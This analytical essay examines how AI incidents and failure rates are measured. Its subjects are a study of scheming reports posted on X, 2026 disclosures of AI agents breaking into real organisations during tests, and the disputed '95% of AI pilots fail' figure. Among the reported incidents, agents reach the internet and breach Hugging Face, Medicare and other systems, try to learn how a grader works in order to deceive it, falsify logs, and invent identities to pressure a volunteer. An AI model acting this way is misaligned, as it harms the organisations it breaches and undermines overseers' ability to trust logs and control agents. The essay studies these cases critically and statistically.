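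The Centre defends its use of unverified reports by comparing its method with the Yellow Card scheme, through which patients in the UK can report suspected reactions to medicines. The regulator cannot be sure that every report is right, but the reports are still valuable in aggregate. This is a fair argument for using posts on X as an early warning, but a weaker one for using them to measure a trend. A medicines regulator can compare reports with the number of prescriptions and with clinical trials in which some patients did not take the drug, and it can ask a patient for more details. The Centre had no count of AI sessions, and it investigated the background of only some incidents.

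### Why the fivefold rise is hard to interpret

The study's headline finding is that incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first 32 days to 319 in the last 32. Statistical tests show that a rise this large is extremely unlikely to be due to chance, but they establish only that more posts qualified and don't identify the cause.

To allow for growing interest in the subject, Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared the rise in incidents with two baselines. Posts that passed pre-screening grew 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449, and posts that combined a mention of AI with a negative reaction grew 1.3-fold. Incidents rose nearly threefold as a share of pre-screened posts, from 0.21 to 0.60 percent. The researchers also fitted a regression to the daily incident counts and estimated growth of about 47 percent a month. Controlling for the volume of both types of post lowered the estimate to about 27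 percent, so general discussion accounts for a good part of the rise but not all of it.

Dividing incidents by pre-screened posts removes any change that affects all complaints about AI equally. If users became twice as willing to post about every sort of AI trouble, both counts would double and the ratio would stay the same. The ratio does change if people start using AI differently, for example by switching from chatbots to agents. A screenshot of an agent deleting a database is much more likely to score 5 than one of a chatbot giving a bad answer. In the following invented example, 0.1 percent of chatbot users' posts and 3.5 percent of agent users' posts qualify as incidents in both months.

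| | Posts, first month | Incidents, first month | Posts, last month | Incidents, last month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot users | 30,000 | 30 | 45,200 | 45 |
| Agent users | 1,000 | 35 | 7,800 | 273 |
| Total | 31,000 | 65 | 53,000 | 318 |

These totals almost exactly match the study's, although no AI system in the example behaves worse in the last month than in the first. The whole increase comes from more people posting about agents.

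Several new products came out during the study period, including OpenClaw in November 2025 and new coding models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A new agent attracts users eager to test it and share what happens, so it can generate more reports per session than an established one. It may also misbehave more often. The ratio of incidents to posts can't distinguish between these explanations.

Better evidence would raise the count too, because the score measures how well a post documents an incident. Under the prompt, a well-evidenced minor incident should score higher than a dramatic claim without evidence. Suppose that for every first-month incident that scored 5 or more, another two scored 4 because the screenshot cut off part of the conversation. If users then learned to post complete transcripts, the count would triple from 65 to 195 without any additional incidents. They could learn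 this from publicized cases. The matplotlib dispute took place in February, at the start of the final month, and anyone who followed it saw what a convincing report looks like.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues mention most of these possibilities. They write that the rise could reflect more capable models, wider use of agents, a greater propensity to scheme or changes in reporting, and that their method cannot reliably track changes in propensity. Elsewhere they are less careful, and say that incidents "are increasing sharply" and that the data can indicate whether prevalence is rising or falling. The second claim holds only if reporting is stable, and they give no evidence that it is.

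The study's caveats got less attention as its finding spread. The Centre's launch statement, reposted as SoylentNews' *Centre for Long-Term Resilience finds a 5x increase in scheming-related AI incidents*, called the trend striking and noted that it coincided with the release of more agentic models. Press coverage then described a change in the systems themselves, as in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Systems Show Rising Tendency to Ignore Instructions, Study Finds*. The OECD monitor filed the study's nearly 700 incidents as a single incident under a headline that the study's data can't support, OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026).

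### The check on the scoring

Since Claude decided which posts counted, the results depend on how well it scored them. Shaffer Shane and colleagues tested this on 52 posts they had selected themselves. Some contained examples of each behaviour, and others had turned up in the search but were considered irrelevant by the researchers. Two experts scored every post. If their scores differed by more than two points, they discussed the post until the scores converged. Otherwise, the average became the consensus score. Nine language models then scored each post three times.

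The measure of agreement was quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for ordered scales. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. The weighted version penalises large disagreements more heavily:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared difference between the scores) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

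The two experts' agreement with each other was 0.70. Claude Opus 4.6's agreement with their consensus was 0.77, the highest of the nine models, so the team used it to score all the posts.

Claude's 0.77 agreement with the experts' average is about what one would expect from another human expert, so it doesn't mean that Claude is a better judge. An average of two people's scores is less erratic than either person's own, so almost any competent rater will agree better with the average than the two people agree with each other. If two experts agree at 0.70, a third expert of the same quality should reach about 0.76 against their average.

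The figure is probably also a little too high, because the same 52 posts served both to choose the model and to measure its performance. Each model's result is partly luck, and the best result of nine is likely to be a lucky one. If nine equally good models each had a typical random error of 0.05, the winner would on average look about 0.07 better than it was. The real bias is likely to be smaller, since the models differed in quality and any oddities in the 52 posts affected all of them. Testing the chosen model on new posts would have removed this bias.

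More seriously, weighted kappa is a poor measure of agreement on the decision that matters, which is whether a post scores 4 or 5. Suppose the experts give 26 posts a 0 and the other 26 a 5, while the model gives the first group a 0 and the second a 4. The average squared difference is 0.5, against 10.5 expected by chance, so weighted kappa is 0.95. By the usual standards this is nearly perfect agreement, but the model would have rejected every incident that the experts accepted.

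The test was also too small to rule out a damaging number of false positives. Only about one in 200 pre-screened posts scored 5 or more. If Claude wrongly gave such a score to one irrelevant post in 400, there would be about 456 false reports, roughly half of the 895 accepted posts. Even if all 52 test posts had been irrelevant and Claude had rejected every one, the true false positive rate could have been as high as 5.6 percent. The team could have learned more by asking experts to read a random sample of the accepted posts and another of the posts that Claude scored 3 or 4.

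Claude was also the most consistent of the nine models, with an average agreement of 0.98 between its repeated runs. That rules out erratic scoring, but not errors repeated in every run.

### Later counts, and two sources with a denominator

The Centre has continued the collection as the Loss of Control Observatory. In August, The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reported that the Observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July, almost double the number in June. Eastern Eye puts the total for 2026 at more than 1,600. The OECD monitor logged the July figure as another single entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026).

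An unsigned web post, *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents*, gives the July count as 306, up 93.67 percent, which implies 158 in June. If these numbers are right, July averaged 9.9 incidents a day, about the same as the 10.0 a day in the last month of the original study. The daily number had halved by June and then recovered, whereas growth of 47 percent a month would have produced well over 1,500 incidents in July. July could still be a record for a calendar month, because the study's final period, 9 February to 12 March, was not a calendar month.

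Changes in what people post, or in how the Observatory finds and scores posts, may explain why the number of cases halved by June and doubled again in July. These explanations seem at least as plausible as such large swings in how likely AI agents were to misbehave, or people briefly ceasing to use them, both of which are hard to believe. Also in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* notes that this drew wider attention to such events, which may well have encouraged users to report their own.

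Unlike the Observatory, developers can count all sessions and so estimate how often incidents occur. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its own staff's coding-agent sessions over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system, and none triggered the highest level, which covers coherent scheming. Assuming at least ten million sessions, that is at most about one moderate alert per 10,000. The monitor flagged every incident that employees had reported and others that they had not, so voluntary reports missed some cases even inside an AI company. OpenAI's figures exclude any incidents that both the monitor and the employees missed.

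AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, which also funded the Centre's study, found a much higher rate. Agents went beyond the permitted scope in 10 of the 122 test runs it reviewed, or 8 percent. Those 10 runs contained 19 separate actions, most of them part of one agent's sustained activity, so counting actions instead of runs would nearly double the figure. Both AISI's 8 percent and OpenAI's 0.01 percent could be correct, because AISI counted any action outside the scope of a test, while OpenAI counted alerts above a severity threshold during mostly routine work. Neither rate can be applied to the people who post on X, because nobody has counted their sessions.

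## AI companies' own incident reports in 2026

Companies seldom mention AI failures in their securities filings, but from July 2026 several published reports that their own models had broken into other organisations' computers. These incidents happened during testing, training or internal research, so there were no customers to report them. The public learned of them because a company, a government or a journalist chose to reveal them.

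On July 16, Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI's technical report dates the break-in to July 11–13. On July 19, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to notice unusual activity by agents taking a cybersecurity test, and the next day they connected it with Hugging Face. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), they found out when they asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials that the agents had obtained and learned that it had already done so. OpenAI announced its role on July 21.

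That announcement led Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into three real organisations while attacking targets that were meant to be simulated. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its contractor, Irregular, left a connection open.

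Irregular also tested models for other companies and told all the affected ones about the problem in late July, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. Google confirmed this on September 18, after the Wall Street Journal reported it, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. By then, OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents in Irregular's tests.

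Two other OpenAI cases took longer to become public. On June 18 (June 19 in Australia), an agent researching medical spending broke into a portal for Australian Medicare statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) cites documents tabled in parliament showing that OpenAI had recorded the breach by August 12 but did not email the responsible agency until September 10. The prime minister announced the breach on September 23. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki earlier in the year, and that OpenAI had confirmed this only after Reuters broke the story.

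| Case | When it happened | Discovery | Public disclosure | What led to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three organisations | April to July | July 23–24, log review | July 30 | Anthropic's review, prompted by OpenAI's announcement |
| Google, three companies | May | Late July, notice from Irregular | September 18 | Wall Street Journal report |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | June 18 | By August 12, log review | September 23 | Prime minister's statement, after OpenAI's email of September 10 |
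| OpenAI, Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 19–20, security alert | July 21 | OpenAI's investigation, after Hugging Face's own announcement |
| AISI, cybersecurity test | July 25–28 | July 28, security alert | Early August | AISI's investigation |
| OpenAI, German wiki | Earlier in 2026 | Weeks before the press report | By September 7 | Reuters report |
| Meta, Irregular's test | Unknown | Late July, notice from Irregular | By September 18 | Unknown |

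The companies disclosed all seven cases between July 21 and September 23. The five with known start dates began between April and July. Anyone who checked the companies' announcements on July 15 would have found none of these cases, although at least four had already begun.

News-based collections can shift the dates further. The OECD monitor's record *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is dated September 1, but its summary places the break-ins between April and July. A chart based on record dates would therefore show an April break-in under September.

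A log review can produce a surge in disclosed incidents even if the models' behaviour never changes. Suppose a company's agents break into two systems every month from January, and nobody notices until a review at the end of July finds all fourteen cases. From then on, the company discloses each case in the month it happens. Counted by disclosure date, there are no cases for six months, fourteen in July and two in August. A reader could mistake this constant failure rate for a sudden crisis followed by a rapid improvement.

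Counting incidents by the date they happened removes the false surge but leaves recent periods incomplete, as in the AI Incident Database. The Medicare breach took 97 days to become public. With the same delay, a breach in mid-August would not become public until late November.

The seven cases are also not independent evidence. Anthropic looked for incidents because of OpenAI's announcement, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a wider review begun after the Hugging Face incident. Irregular attributed Google's case to the same problem that had affected the other companies. The incidents in Irregular's tests count as four by company, but might count as one by underlying fault. After the first two announcements, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures in nine days show that the risk is real but do not establish an industry pattern.

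### What the log reviews searched

Anthropic's review is unusual because it includes the total number of runs searched. The company searched 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found six in which a model broke into a real organisation's systems, or about 4.3 per 100,000. Four of the six runs affected the same organisation, and counting those four as one incident halves the rate.

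This rate covers only cybersecurity tests, not Claude's training or its use by Anthropic's staff or customers. The search was also specifically for models that had reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed, so the review would not necessarily have counted other kinds of misbehavior.

Even for cybersecurity tests, 141,006 may be the wrong denominator for judging how Claude behaves when somebody accidentally leaves a connection open. All six runs involved Irregular's environment, and Anthropic does not say how many of the other runs did. If 6,000 runs had the same fault, the rate among them would be one in 1,000, more than twenty times the overall figure, and if only 600 did, it would be one in 100.

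A review can also miss incidents. Anthropic doesn't estimate how many its search missed, and rereading a small sample would not give a good estimate because incidents are so rare. If staff reread 300 randomly chosen runs that the search had cleared and found no incident, up to about 1 percent of all cleared runs, or about 1,400, could still contain one. A more informative test would be to insert transcripts of known break-ins and measure what share the search finds.

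Anthropic later reported a fourth incident. The review of 141,006 runs had not found it, either because the search missed it or because it occurred outside those runs.

OpenAI's review was far larger, covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" according to Information Age, but the public accounts do not give the total number of incidents it found. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, an OpenAI spokesperson says the review identified activity involving several Australian government websites. Australia's deputy prime minister said the agents' visits to three sites besides the Medicare portal appeared entirely normal. Counting every site as a breach would therefore overstate the number of breaches in Australia.

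OpenAI had released details only of its agents' attack on Hugging Face, though it had acknowledged that they targeted other sites. Outside researchers traced its agents to text-sharing sites and to Vanderbilt University, where the agents had requested a single news page tens of thousands of times (Fortune, 2026).

### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

Ten of AISI's 122 runs (8 percent) included unsanctioned actions, and all ten came from one hacking challenge, which AISI tried with seven models. After an alert on July 28, AISI used software and human experts to review all the runs. In the most serious case, an agent invented identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code, but the volunteer refused.

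The 8 percent average depends on the mix of models tested. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of 43 runs (21 percent), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3 percent), and the other five models in none of 44. If AISI had used only Mythos 5, the headline figure might have been 21 percent.

The conditions also made such actions more likely than in ordinary uses, such as editing a letter with a chatbot, where almost none of these conditions exist. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. The task was to hack a simulated network, and nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the rules.

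If the runs were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval would be roughly 4 to 15 percent. But one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so the runs were not fully independent and the true uncertainty is larger.

The choice of evaluation may also bias the figure upward. AISI published the results of these 122 runs because something had gone wrong in them. If nine other evaluations of the same size had produced no unsanctioned actions, the rate across all ten would be 10 out of 1,220, or 0.8 percent. AISI is auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour, which could show how unusual this one was.

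The measured rate depends heavily on the setting and the definition. AISI's 8 percent is about 1,900 times the rate in Anthropic's review, even though the affected runs in both cases lacked the usual safeguards. Anthropic counted break-ins at real organisations, while AISI used a broader definition that included failed attempts. Because the rates differ so much between two sets of cybersecurity tests, neither can serve as an estimate for ordinary use. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other contexts.

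### OpenAI's account and the outside investigation

OpenAI published its technical report on August 26, the same day that an investigation by outside researchers it had invited came out. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of its models for the analysis.

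OpenAI set the period the investigators could examine, June 26 to July 13, and agreed with them on seven questions, including which models took part and whether the agents hid their actions. The agreement did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour or how well OpenAI had responded. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the text. The investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

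These limits matter because some of the most damaging facts were outside the investigators' remit. In its own report, OpenAI traced the agents' unauthorised communication back to May and said that staff investigated an alert on June 27 and decided that they did not need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI disclosed more here than it would have in a purely self-serving account, but the investigators did not check this part of its report.

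The transcripts from OpenAI show how evidence can be biased even inside a company. OpenAI first supplied about 285, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search is more likely to find agents that joined the attack than agents that knew about it and stayed out. When the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main message board where the attack was organised, whether or not they had joined in. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts.

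Wijk and colleagues then drew a random sample of 100 messages from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. The check could not cover messages agents exchanged elsewhere, though other evidence suggested that these were a small minority.

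The investigators could not question the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also had far too much text to read, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They warn that these agents made errors that took time to catch, and probably others that nobody caught.

The two reports explain the attack somewhat differently. OpenAI writes that the agents inferred that Hugging Face might host material relevant to their tasks, including solutions. Wijk and colleagues believe the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it, rather than to steal answers. The difference would affect how a researcher classifies the incident, since looking up an answer is a simpler form of cheating than deceiving the grader.

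The investigators also estimate that agents falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts. The falsifications they found were obvious, small-scale experiments, and they saw no sign of successful large-scale falsification. But a log review is reliable only if the logs are accurate, and some of the agents under review were trying to change them.

OpenAI drew on the investigators' work for its own report, so agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than agreement between independent reports would be. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication or test its claims. METR has called for much deeper investigations that would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs, and The Decoder reports that METR expects these could take weeks or months.

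Even a detailed investigation of one incident does not give a failure rate. Wijk and colleagues count about 1,200 agents on the message board, of which 700, or 58 percent, took part in the attack. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the share of all agents that attacked is between 0.7 and 7 percent. The attackers also found and encouraged one another through the board, so their decisions to attack Hugging Face were not independent. To estimate how often such an attack develops, a researcher would need to know how many comparable batches of agents OpenAI had run without one.

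### Reasons to disclose and reasons to stay silent

A company has little to gain from silence once a victim has gone public. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and was investigating it when OpenAI recognised its own role, so that role might well have become public anyway. Anthropic had more choice about disclosure, because the two victims it managed to reach had not noticed anything. It published its account six days after finding the incidents. By then it had told those victims and Irregular, any of whom could have gone public, but it had started its search without that pressure.

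Disclosure can also improve a company's reputation. In its post, Anthropic stresses that it found the incidents through its own review and that its newest model stopped after identifying its target as real, though it also warns against drawing firm conclusions from three isolated incidents. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that some commentators wondered whether the disclosures were a stunt to advertise powerful models. Hugging Face's earlier announcement of one incident makes that incident hard to dismiss as a stunt, but a wish to impress could still influence which incidents companies describe in detail.

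Publishing details also has drawbacks. ETV Bharat contrasted Gemini, which had stopped itself, with Claude, which it said had not, although Anthropic had reported that one of its three models did stop. Google avoided such comparisons for several weeks by saying nothing publicly. It told the three affected companies but saw no need for a public announcement because, it said, its safety checks had worked as intended. Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* adds that Google did not regard the behaviour as misalignment.

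Whether the public hears about an incident can depend on how the company classifies it. OpenAI treated the Hugging Face attack as a security incident, which has an established response procedure, and disclosed it a day after making the connection. It saw the wiki activity as another example of a kind of misalignment it had already described in its research, and did not announce it. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI acknowledges that neither it nor the industry has a standard for reporting misalignment found in training and testing.

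Outside investigators face a related dilemma. As long as companies can choose whether to admit them, a harsh report on one incident may reduce the chance that outsiders get to examine the next. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew their work might discourage companies from inviting researchers in after future incidents, and that this influenced their judgement while drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions.

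## The claim that 95% of corporate AI pilots fail, and how its respondents were recruited

Researchers can ask companies about their failures instead of waiting for them to publish, but the result then depends on which companies they ask and who agrees to talk. The best-known result of this kind is that 95 percent of corporate AI pilots fail. A pilot is a limited trial of a tool before a company decides whether to adopt it. The figure comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report by NANDA, a project that grew out of the MIT Media Lab and develops infrastructure for AI agents. Fortune (2025) brought the figure to a wide audience on August 18 and three days later ran the headline *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*.

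From January to June 2025, Challapally and colleagues interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and reviewed more than 300 AI projects that companies had publicly announced. Fortune's first article instead reported 150 interviews and 350 survey answers.

### What the 95 percent is a share of

*The GenAI Divide* contains three versions of the claim, which count organisations, pilots and tools respectively. Its summary states that "95% of organizations are getting zero return", and two sentences later that 5 percent of pilots are extracting millions in value. A later passage states that 5 percent of custom AI tools reach production.

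The only data behind them is a chart about organisations. It covers tools that a company builds or buys for a particular task, such as reviewing contracts. Of all the organisations, 60 percent had investigated such a tool, 20 percent had piloted one and 5 percent had successfully implemented one. The failure rate depends on which of these groups is the denominator:

| Denominator | Successes per 100 organisations | Size of group per 100 organisations | Share without a success |
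|---|---|---|---|
| All organisations | 5 | 100 | 95% |
| Those that investigated a tool | 5 | 60 | 92% |
| Those that piloted a tool | 5 | 20 | 75% |

The 95 percent is therefore a share of all organisations, and 80 of every 95 organisations counted as failures never ran a pilot. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity, compares this to saying that 95 percent of Tinder users have failing marriages when most have never been on a date. The claim of zero return is also hard to reconcile with the chart's figures for general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. Half of organisations had piloted these chatbots, and 40 percent had successfully implemented them.

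Wiblin concludes that about a quarter of the pilots succeeded, but the chart can't show that either, because it counts organisations. Suppose 20 organisations run five pilots each, and five of them have one successful pilot each. A quarter of the organisations have then had a success, but 95 of the 100 pilots have failed, so the headline would be correct even though the chart doesn't support it. The interviewers asked how many pilots each organisation had launched since January 2024 and how many were now deployed at scale. The answers would show what share of the pilots succeeded, but Challapally and colleagues did not publish them.

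Challapally and colleagues give one pair of figures that seems to describe individual projects. Tools from outside partners reached deployment about 67 percent of the time, and tools built in-house about 33 percent. The paper also reports that most projects were in-house, so if a third of those reached deployment, the overall share can't be as low as 5 percent. However, the table labels the figures as percentages of deployments, and they add up to almost exactly 100, so they may only show what share of the successful tools came from each source.

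### What counted as a failure

The chart counts a task-specific tool as successfully implemented if users or executives said it had a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit. The appendix defines success as deployment beyond the pilot phase with measurable performance indicators, and adds that the researchers measured financial return six months after the pilot. A tool could meet only one of these definitions, because the chart's definition relies on opinion rather than measurement.

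Both standards are strict. As Wiblin notes, a project counts as a failure if it breaks even, or if it will become profitable next year. Since the research ended in June 2025, only pilots that had finished by December 2024 could have had a full six months of follow-up. Challapally and colleagues also found that large companies took nine months or longer to go from pilot to full implementation, so a check at six months could come before the tool was fully in use. They acknowledge that the short period may understate success.

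A pilot can also stall even if the AI system works. When Challapally and colleagues asked what kept pilots from expanding, respondents rated unwillingness to adopt new tools as the biggest obstacle, followed by concerns about output quality. A collection of AI failures that included every stalled pilot would mix faulty systems with working ones that staff wouldn't adopt.

### Criticism, and the lack of a reply

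*Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (Raynovich, 2025) quotes Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, who read the report several times and could not work out where the 95 percent came from. Werbach objected that a tool can produce some return without having a marked and sustained effect. He called on NANDA to release its data or retract the report.

Raynovich also cites his own database of more than 130 corporate AI projects with documented benefits. He concludes that 95 percent of companies can't possibly be failing if some of the largest are succeeding. This doesn't follow, because 130 successes among 2,600 companies would be a success rate of 5 percent. As he partly concedes, his database has the opposite selection bias from a collection of failures. Because it includes only successes, it also can't show what share of projects succeed.

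The small number of interviews is another weakness. Challapally and colleagues don't say how many organisations the chart covers, but Wiblin infers that it is probably the 52 they interviewed. Five percent would then be two or three organisations. With three successes out of 52, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 16 percent. If ten organisations ran pilots and three succeeded, the interval for their success rate runs from 7 to 65 percent. Even these wide intervals assume a random sample. The appendix mentions confidence intervals, but the report doesn't give any.

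Wiblin also points out that all four authors work on AI agents or related systems. In the report, they blame the failures on tools that don't learn or remember, recommend agents as the solution, and name NANDA as part of the infrastructure for agents. The 5 percent figure may still be right, but "marked" and "sustained" are vague terms that gave whoever classified the answers considerable discretion.

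The authors don't seem to have published a reply or the underlying data. In December 2025, MIT's media relations office described the report as unpublished work that had not been peer-reviewed. The report does list limitations, including possible selection bias and definitions of success that varied between organisations. It also calls the figures in the chart "directionally accurate", a much weaker claim than the one in the summary.

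### Surveys with a stated sampling method

For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. An earlier version of the paper, by Davis, Foster and colleagues (2026), describes the samples as stratified, meaning the researchers divided firms into groups and sampled from each. This prevents one kind of firm from dominating the sample merely because it is easier to reach, but the executives who answer may still differ from those who don't.

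Yotzov and colleagues found that nine in ten executives reported no impact from AI on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. In the earlier version of their paper, the share is over 80 percent. Both figures could be true if 90 percent reported no effect on employment, 90 percent reported no effect on productivity, and somewhat fewer reported no effect on either.

These numbers measure effects on a firm's overall productivity, not whether its AI pilots succeeded, so they don't support the 95 percent figure. A new tool could save a large company a million dollars a year without changing its overall productivity enough for an executive to notice. The respondents also include firms that don't use AI. Davis and colleagues found that about 70 percent of firms used it. If the other 30 percent all reported no effect, the 10 percent of firms that saw one make up about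 14 percent of AI users.

The US Census Bureau asks a nationally representative sample of firms about their use of AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses these data, reports that 18 percent of firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, dates the responses to the four-country survey to the same three months. The gap between 18 and 70 percent is probably due in part to which firms each survey covers and how it counts them. In the Census data alone, weighting each firm by its number of employees raises the share from 18 to 32 percent, because large firms use AI more. The phrase "95 percent of organisations" could likewise mean that every organisation counts equally or that larger ones count for more.

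Judging by the Census figures, the organisations in NANDA's sample had probably gone much further with AI than the average US firm, even allowing for differences between the questions. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), around 9 percent of US firms expected at the start of 2025 to be using AI within six months, and about that share were using it at the end of June. In NANDA's sample from the same six months, 20 percent of organisations had piloted a custom tool and 40 percent had implemented a chatbot. The Census Bureau was then asking only about AI used to produce goods or services. It extended the question to all business functions in November 2025, so the apparent doubling from 9 to 18 percent isn't all growth.

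NANDA's result can't be compared directly with a Wharton survey that seemed to show the opposite, because the two used different bars for success. Romero (2025), in *Why You Can't Trust Most AI Studies*, notes that ten weeks after the 95 percent figure went viral, Wharton reported that 75 percent of enterprises already had a positive return on generative AI. A positive return is a lower bar than the marked and sustained return in NANDA's result.

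None of these surveys measures how often pilots fail. To do that, researchers would need to sample companies at random, ask each for a list of its pilots, and check every pilot after the same length of time.

### What recruiting through contacts does

*The GenAI Divide* doesn't explain how the researchers found their 52 organisations. They may have used their own contacts, as many interview studies do, but the report doesn't confirm this. The 153 survey answers came from four conferences, so leaders who attended more of them could have had more opportunities to answer, and those who attended none had no opportunity. Challapally and colleagues acknowledge that the companies willing to talk may be more experimental or more cautious than others, so the direction of the bias is unknown.

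Network sampling has a more predictable effect, because a person with many contacts is more likely to know someone already in the study. Suppose half of all teams have 20 contacts each and fail 5 percent of the time, while the other half have five contacts each and fail 25 percent of the time. The true failure rate is 15 percent. If researchers reach teams in proportion to their contacts, 80 percent of answers come from the well-connected teams.

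| | Answers | Failures | Weight per answer | Weighted answers | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams with 20 contacts | 80 | 4 | 1/20 | 4 | 0.2 |
| Teams with 5 contacts | 20 | 5 | 1/5 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 100 | 9 | | 8 | 1.2 |

The raw failure rate is 9 percent. Weighting each answer by one over the team's number of contacts gives both groups equal influence again and restores the true rate of 15 percent (1.2/8).

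The correction makes the estimate less precise because half of the weighted estimate depends on only 20 answers. The 100 answers are about as precise as a random sample of 48. The estimate also depends on accurate counts of contacts. If the well-connected teams reported ten contacts instead of 20, the weighted rate would be 11.7 percent.

If half of the teams that failed declined to answer, the formula for unequal response would give an observed rate of 8.1 percent, even with perfect weights. Weighting also cannot account for teams with no contacts in the network, because they never enter the sample.

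Contacts also tend to resemble one another. They may work in the same industry, hire the same consultants or buy from the same supplier. A head of procurement told Challapally and colleagues that, with so many AI products on offer, the company relied heavily on recommendations and referrals from its network. If five acquaintances bought the same poor product on one another's advice, researchers who interviewed all of them would count five failures that had the same cause.

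Similar answers carry less information than their number suggests. If researchers recruit companies in clusters of m, and the correlation between answers within a cluster is c, then

effective number of answers = number of answers / (1 + (m − 1)c)

Suppose 13 acquaintances each introduce four companies, for 52 interviews in total, and the correlation c is 0.3. The effective number is 52/1.9, or about 27. More introductions from the same 13 acquaintances would add less and less, and could never raise the effective number above about 43.

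### Respondent-driven sampling

Respondent-driven sampling is a method for making usable estimates from a sample recruited through contacts. The sociologist Douglas Heckathorn introduced it in 1997 for hidden populations, such as people who inject drugs, that have no membership list. Researchers start with a few members of the group and give each a small number of coupons to pass on to others. Everyone who brings in a coupon answers the questions, says how many members of the group they know, and receives coupons to pass on. Limiting the coupons stops a few popular people from recruiting most of the sample and lengthens the recruitment chains.

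Long chains matter because of a mathematical property of networks. If each person passes a coupon to a randomly chosen contact, then after enough steps the chance that it reaches any particular person is proportional to that person's number of contacts, wherever the chain began. Erik Volz and Heckathorn used this in 2008 to derive an estimator that works like the weighted table above. If dᵢ is the number of contacts that person i reports, and yᵢ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, then

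estimated failure rate = Σ(yᵢ/dᵢ) / Σ(1/dᵢ)

The derivation assumes that contacts are mutual, that chains of contacts connect the whole population, and that people know how many contacts they have. It also assumes that each person recruits at random from their contacts, and that the same person can be recruited twice. This last assumption does little harm, even if it is false, when the sample is small compared with the population.

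Real recruitment often violates these assumptions. *The Sensitivity of Respondent-driven Sampling Method* (2010) tests the method by violating its assumptions one at a time. It cites earlier simulations in which Gile and Handcock found possible bias when people prefer to recruit certain contacts, and when nobody can take part twice. In a survey of companies, a manager might pass the invitation to the colleague with the best success story. The weights can't correct for this because they depend only on how many contacts each person has.

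The method can also make an estimate look more certain than it is. *Network Structure and Biased Variance Estimation in Respondent Driven Sampling* (2013) examines the usual ways of calculating the margin of error. They assume that whether a recruit has the characteristic being studied, such as a failed AI pilot, depends only on whether the recruiter has it. But a recruitment chain that starts among banks may stay among banks for many steps, whatever happened to each bank's pilot. The assumption failed in all 215 school and university networks in the study, and the standard calculations substantially understated the uncertainty.

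Researchers can apply respondent-driven sampling to a finished set of interviews only if somebody recorded who recruited whom and how many contacts each person had, and *The GenAI Divide* doesn't report either.

### Anecdotes from a research community

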